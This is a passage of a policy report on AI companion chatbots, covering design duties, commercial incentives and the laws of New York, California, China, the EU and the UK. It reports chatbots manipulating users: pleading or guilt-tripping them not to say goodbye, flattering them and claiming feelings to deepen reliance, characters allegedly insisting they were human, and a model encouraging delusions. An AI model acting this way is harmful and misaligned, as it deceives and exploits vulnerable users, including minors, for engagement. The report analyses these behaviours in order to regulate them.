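A rule that chatbots let users leave without pressure needs an exception for users at risk of suicide. If someone has just said she wants to die and then says goodbye, the chatbot should not simply wish her good night. It can give her a crisis line and urge her to contact someone, without begging her to stay for its own sake.

Privacy is a better reason than attachment for letting users see and delete memories, since memory had little effect on closeness in the trials. People in the four-week trial were ready to confide in a chatbot before they were much attached to it. Their comfort in disclosing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, while their average scores for the other signs of attachment ranged from 42 to 50.

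OpenAI's new Model Spec makes it more important for users to have a visible record of what the model remembers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec has a subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. By Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows silently or mention it naturally where it can. This improves conversation, but a user who never hears a memory mentioned won't know to correct it unless she can look it up.

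An attached user might also erase a year of shared history with a companion after a bad evening and want it back the next morning. The company could hold the deleted history for a week before destroying it, but then it would be keeping data the user had asked it to remove. Offering both immediate and delayed deletion would let the user choose.

### Watching for signs of dependence

Kirk and colleagues want systems that flag problematic patterns before they develop. Similarly, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people and professionals. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped the company with this work.

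Detecting dependence requires reading the most private things people type. Checking only the current conversation intrudes less than scoring each user's messages over months, but it will also miss more cases because dependence develops slowly. False alarms matter too, because a contented user may resent a warning that her friendship looks unhealthy. A company that can tell which users are most dependent also knows who is least likely to cancel if it raises the price. If it monitors at all, it should keep the results from the people who set prices and send notifications.

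*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are building simulated users who talk to a chatbot over time, so that developers could see how it responds to growing reliance before releasing it. Because private chats are hard to obtain, the team is also studying court documents, which describe only relationships that ended badly. Simulated users cannot become attached, so they can help show how a chatbot treats a dependent person but not how many people will come to depend on it. Tests before release would still catch the worst replies without intruding on anyone's privacy.

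Monitoring users after a product's release is easier to defend when they agree to it. A companion app could offer a short monthly questionnaire about sleep, friends and failed attempts to use the app less, and show the answers only to the user.

### Pointing users towards other people

Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that flattering chatbots can make human company seem worse by comparison. An AI that encouraged contact with friends might offset that. The best sign that such encouragement can work is Dunn's experiment, in which people rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI and were then more likely to have it.

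To a user with no friend to call, advice to seek support from other people can sound like a rejection from her only listener. It also loses its effect with repetition. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A specific suggestion, such as asking whether her sister knows about the trouble at work, should help more than a standard line about reaching out to loved ones, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

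Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a gentler approach. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, not out of compulsion. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules for how its models should act. An approach based on character suits cases that no rule covers, but it gives outsiders less to check.

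On the same problem, OpenAI's Spec appeals to human agency and warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It gives the example of an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send it. By the same principle, a companion chatbot could mention that a user hasn't talked about her friends for a while, but could not cut the conversation short to make her see them.

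### Stronger limits for minors

The argument that adults should be free to choose a relationship with a chatbot does not apply in the same way to a 14-year-old, because valid consent requires the capacity to give it. However, evidence about minors is limited, since the large trials enrolled adults and most of what is known about harm to teenagers comes from lawsuits. The case for stronger limits for minors therefore rests on precaution and the severity of the worst outcomes.

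Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It would limit them to two hours a day until then and introduce new age checks. For teenagers the company could identify, the ban removed the risk of another romance like Sewell Setzer's on that platform. It also ended many teenagers' existing relationships with its chatbots within a month, and some of those teenagers may have moved to apps with fewer safeguards.

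OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT, but under different rules from adults. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes break reminders in long sessions, as well as parental controls and parent notifications informed by advice from an expert council. Notifying a parent could save a child's life, but it could also expose a child who had confided about the parent, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it. Limiting alerts to signs of serious danger would reduce that risk.

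Replika's terms restrict it to adults, but the company can't enforce that rule unless it knows how old its users are. Manzini and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority cited the lack of age verification when it ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. Checking ages properly means collecting identity documents or facial scans from adults as well, many of whom would rather not be identified as having an intimate relationship with a chatbot.

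### Before a companion changes or closes

Manzini and colleagues illustrate the duty of care with the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a support programme because an AI assistant already helps her find her way around the city. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, she is worse off than if it had never existed. Manzini and colleagues ask developers to take steps to limit the harm when they discontinue a service, including harm to people who rely on an assistant for companionship.

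Users grieved after Replika's update, Soulmate's closure and the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which supports this duty, but none of these cases shows how much notice helps. OpenAI gave 15 days' warning before it finally retired GPT-4o. Longer notice would give people more time to save their conversations and try alternatives, but it might also prolong their dread. An export file preserves the conversations but not the companion's manner, which many users missed most, so letting users access both the old and new versions for a while may help them more.

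A company sometimes has good reason to withdraw a model at once. If the model is encouraging delusions, keeping it available for another three months to spare attached users would endanger others. Running old models also takes computing power that a failing company may not be able to afford. A bankrupt firm is unlikely to keep a promise of support after closure unless it set money aside while it was solvent.

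### Tests and commercial pressure

Each of these duties allows some kind of outside test, and each conflicts with revenue somewhere:

| Duty | A possible test | Where it conflicts with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models after weeks of use | Ask which measurements decided a release and when the company took them | First impressions win new subscribers |
| Limit relationship-seeking | Send fixed emotional messages and count replies that claim to miss or need the user | Moderate warmth makes a product more engaging |
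| Never obstruct a goodbye | Send prepared farewells and cancellation requests | Pleas lengthen sessions and may delay cancellations |
| Let users see and delete memories | Plant a fact, delete it and look for it in later replies | A history that exists in only one place makes leaving costly |
| Watch for dependence | Use simulated users whose reliance grows | Dependent users are likely to keep paying |
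| Point users to other people | Randomise the suggestions and measure contact with friends | An evening with friends is an evening away from the app |
| Protect minors | Open accounts that present as a 15-year-old's | Young users may stay for years |
| Prepare users for changes | Check notice dates and try the export file in another product | Old models cost money, and export helps rivals |

The strength of these conflicts depends on how the company earns its money. With a flat subscription, a user who talks for two hours a day pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs more to serve, so the company wants her to keep subscribing but not necessarily to talk longer. Advertising makes each extra hour profitable. In either case, Manzini and colleagues expect the market to favour products that satisfy short-term wants, because people notice short-term wants when they decide whether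 to adopt a product.

OpenAI has rejected part of this incentive. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does them no good. But OpenAI itself would decide which time is beneficial. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and only their behaviour in use can show how closely they follow it.

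Companies have some selfish reasons for restraint. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A company with that goal has a motive to prevent deaths that lead to lawsuits and headlines, but much less motive to help a user who talks to her companion every night, pays every month and has gradually stopped calling her friends.

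## What the law requires of companion products

As of December 2026, most strict rules on companion products protect only minors. Adults in the United States get little more than a notice that the chatbot is not human and, in some states, a referral to a crisis line. China is the main exception because its rules directly address dependence in adults.

The main rules affect different parts of the product:

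| Rule | Status | Frequency and duration | Memory | Availability | Relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Notice every three hours | Only in the definition | None | None |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours (minors) | None | None | None |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Reminder every two hours | Users can copy and delete chats | Easy exit, notice of closure | No inducing of dependence |
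| New York S9051-B (minors) | Starts 1 January 2027 | None | No personal matters from earlier sessions | None | Bans flattery and claimed feelings |
| California SB 1119 (minors) | Main duties start 1 July 2027 | One hour a session, two hours a day | Off by default | Push notifications off by default | Bans romance, flattery and claimed feelings |
| GUARD Act (minors) | Pending in the US Senate | None | None | No access to companions | None |
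| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since 2025, disclosure since August 2026 | None | None | None | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm |

### Which chatbots count as companions

Legislators have to distinguish companions from other chatbots, which is difficult when people use the same assistant for tax returns and companionship. California defines companions by what a chatbot can do. Under SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a companion gives humanlike replies, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT does much more than that, so it probably counts as a companion even when someone uses it only to fix spreadsheets.

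New York's 2025 law covers chatbots that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Read literally, the definition requires all three, so a company could avoid the law by switching off memory. It might lose little by doing so, because in the five-day Google DeepMind trial, people grew closer to a chatbot without memory almost as quickly as to one that remembered them.

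New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), closes that loophole. It covers any generative AI that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot discuss other subjects. The law therefore applies rules about simulated relationships to every general assistant.

China's definition covers services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes work assistants and question-answering tools without that kind of interaction. It is unclear whether the definition covers a general assistant that someone talks to every night for company. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on targeted regulation of these services, the Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise how the services are defined and recommend combining a general definition with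 a list of examples.

Companies have a lot to gain from a narrow definition of companion products. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave out the product that Adam Raine's parents say he confided in.

### Notices and break reminders

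New York requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a long one. Companies must also try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

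California's SB 243 requires companies to tell adults that a companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Companies must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

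These notices can correct the mistaken belief that a companion is human, which some users may hold. Megan Garcia alleges that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people. But most users already know they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. Everyone in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had signed up to talk to an AI, yet their separation distress rose.

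A three-hour reminder also misses most of the contact that could build a bond. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every day will never see one. Participants in the four-week trial had 20 sessions of at most ten minutes each, or three hours and 20 minutes at most. Even back to back, those sessions would have triggered at most one reminder. The rule may still help a teenager who is up talking at three in the morning.

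### California's limits for minors

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable of certain actions", in the words of his veto message (reproduced by the California Legislature). On 10 September 2026 he signed a less strict bill, SB 1119, which lets minors use companions under restrictions. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the final version (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). An industry coalition had opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026).

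From 1 July 2027, companies must give users under 18 four default settings, which only a parent can change. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets them out:

- The companion does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the company's companions is no more than two hours a day.

The daily limit would affect only fairly heavy users, since Character.AI's chief executive has put average use at 80 minutes a day, well below the limit. A teenager could also spend two hours with one company's companion and then open another's. The hourly limit is weaker still, because the law does not define how long a break must be before a new session begins.

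No published trial has tested such a cap. Fang and colleagues found a link between heavy use and worse outcomes, but that link does not show that a cap would help. Turning off notifications reduces frequency more precisely, because it removes only the conversations that the company prompted. A lonely teenager can still open the app when she needs it.

Memory had little effect on closeness in the trials, so the memory setting makes more sense as a privacy measure than as a way to prevent attachment. The law is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen stored conversations, and companies with adequate safeguards can apparently leave memory on for them.

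The change could be painful for teenagers who already have a companion. On 1 July 2027 the companion may stop recognising anything they have told it, and the law does not require the company to warn them.

SB 1119's rules on relationship-seeking fit the evidence better. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, expressing romantic interest in the child or flattering the child excessively. It must not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often. In the four-week trial, such behaviour increased separation distress, at least in adults. The rules would still allow a companion to be friendly, so some of the effect would probably remain.

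Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. If a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The alert to parents is therefore optional at that stage, although Lecher describes it as compulsory. The company also doesn't have to alert a parent if the alert would put the child at risk of serious harm.

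Large companies must commission an independent safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A company the size of Character.AI would almost certainly be exempt, judging by its price at auction. The audits will therefore cover the biggest general assistants but miss most specialised companion apps.

SB 1119 also creates a gap, probably by accident. It deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but sets no date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the old duties would end six months before the new limits begin.

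### New York's list of banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this leaves companies little time to prepare. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Under New York's law, a chatbot talking with someone under 18 may not claim to be human or to have feelings, imply that it has a relationship with the user, present opinions as its own, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about emotions. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) describes the law as a ban on building emotional dependency in minors, though the law's text does not use that phrase. A ban on specific features is easier to enforce, because a tester can check whether a chatbot flatters people but not whether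 a particular teenager depends on it.

It also may not use any information about the user's health or personal life that it got in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. This would prevent a companion from asking a 15-year-old whether her jasmine had dried, or a homework assistant from adapting its explanations to a student who mentioned his dyslexia last week.

This rule has no exception for safety. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help writing goodbye letters to his friends. Read literally, the rule would bar the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to interpret Tuesday's request. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. New York's attorney general can write rules under the law and might be able to do the same.

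Washington State's HB 2225, which also starts on 1 January 2027, addresses the kind of replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the product less or delete an account. This rule would cover "I exist solely for you". Whether it would cover the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, which kept people chatting longest, is less clear because the hint expresses no distress.

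### China's rules on dependence

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Character.AI case often comes up in Chinese policy discussions, and that an influential safety framework had listed dependence on humanlike AI as a risk in September 2025.

The Measures ban companies from aiming to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence through their services. The ban protects adults as well as minors. A company's plans and the metrics it uses to choose between models could show whether it had such a goal, even if its users never became dependent.

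A second ban concerns results, and translations differ on whether a product must damage users' real relationships to break it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates the ban as covering "excessively catering to users", inducing dependence "and" damaging their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". If regulators have to prove damage to relationships, they will rarely succeed, because the effect is hard to detect. Fréget and colleagues needed an experiment with more than 12,000 people to show an average effect on social contact, and an average does not show what happened to any one user.

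When a company notices signs of excessive dependence, it must display a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. This notice has the same weakness as other disclosures, and knowing when to display it requires monitoring private conversations. The Measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary limits that reminder to users who show signs of dependence, while the full translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, applies it to everyone. Under either reading, someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes a day doesn't get the two-hour reminder.

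Much better evidence supports the rule on leaving. When a user asks to exit through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If a typed "good night" counts as a request to exit, the rule would prohibit all five manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. It protects adults without requiring anyone to decide whether they are dependent.

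Companies must also tell users before they close a service, or announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible. The Measures set no minimum notice period. The rule covers closures like Soulmate's, but it might not cover Replika's update or the withdrawal of GPT-4o, because in both cases the service continued while the companion's manner changed.

Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companions. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories, which protects privacy and could let them save a record of the relationship.

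China's maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. In California, negligent violations affecting 1,000 children could cost a company $5 million. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. These measures threaten a large company far more than the fine does.

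### Federal action in the United States

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and they did not restrict any product or accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable because the companies have records of long-term use that outside researchers lack.

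In Congress, the GUARD Act would go further than any of the state laws by banning AI companions for minors. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and create criminal penalties for sexual conduct with minors or soliciting them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The full Senate had not yet voted on it in late June.

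A ban prevents all contact, so regulators would not need to know whether frequency, memory or warmth does the most to create a bond. But it would have the same drawbacks as Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat for minors, on a larger scale.

Other proposals are less drastic. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental controls. Curtis named "unhealthy emotional dependence" among his concerns, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals that also cover chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they were likely to clash with a package the House had already passed and several senators called "toothless".

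### Europe and the United Kingdom

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort a person's behaviour, if these impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

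This ban is hard to apply to ordinary attachment because it requires significant harm. A plea that keeps a user talking for another 90 seconds is manipulative, but the delay itself is hardly significant harm. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would not help a regulator prove that warmth harms users' health, either. The ban is more likely to apply to a companion that threatens suicide when a user tries to end the relationship.

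Since August 2026 the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as it is to most companion users.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority followed its February 2023 order against Replika with a €5 million fine for the app's maker, Luka. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a valid legal basis and had no adequate age checks. Neither finding concerned attachment, although the first could limit a companion's memory, which consists of personal data.

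The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law against manipulative interfaces and addictive design, could fill part of the gap for adults. The European Commission consulted on it in 2025. If the act banned such designs without requiring proof of significant harm, it could cover companions that plead with users not to leave, send unprompted messages or make it hard to cancel.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 fits companion products poorly because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where people encounter content from other users. The regulator, Ofcom, has said that the Act covers platforms where users share chatbots they have made, as they do on Character.AI. But a companion that a company makes itself and that talks privately to each user can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal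 content. Those duties would deal with serious abuses, but they wouldn't stop a companion from telling a user that it is lonely without them, because that breaks no criminal law.

### Objections to the rules

Rules on what a chatbot may say raise a free speech problem in the United States. Judge Conway declined to rule in the Garcia case on whether a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, New York's ban on opinions and flattery will be harder to defend than a time limit, because courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular content. Civil liberties groups have also called the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks for websites with pornography, which minors have no right to see. That ruling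 may not support age checks for companions, because minors do have a right to discuss their friends, their schoolwork and most other things they tell a companion.

Age checks affect adults too. In New York, a company can't accept a user's word that she is an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that avoids government identification or keeps her anonymous, and must delete the data afterwards. These protections are sensible, but an adult who still refuses the check gets the version for minors. A companion she has talked to for three years can then no longer mention anything personal she told it before the switch. California lets companies use an age signal from a phone's operating system or app store, which is less intrusive. A company that does not determine ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

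Strict rules could also take support away from people who have little of it. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. That claim needs better evidence, since the Replika users who said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide were adult students. But New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions could do harm even if companions have few benefits. If a girl writes that she again can't sleep, the chatbot may break the law by asking whether something is upsetting her.

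Another ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards. Parental controls work well when parents are attentive and trustworthy but do less when parents never link an account. This is why California keeps its restrictions in place when no parent is involved.

Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules. California and New York already differ on memory. A single federal law could resolve the conflicts, but it might be weaker than state laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its exceptions, such a law could cancel California's limits for minors before they begin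 in July 2027.
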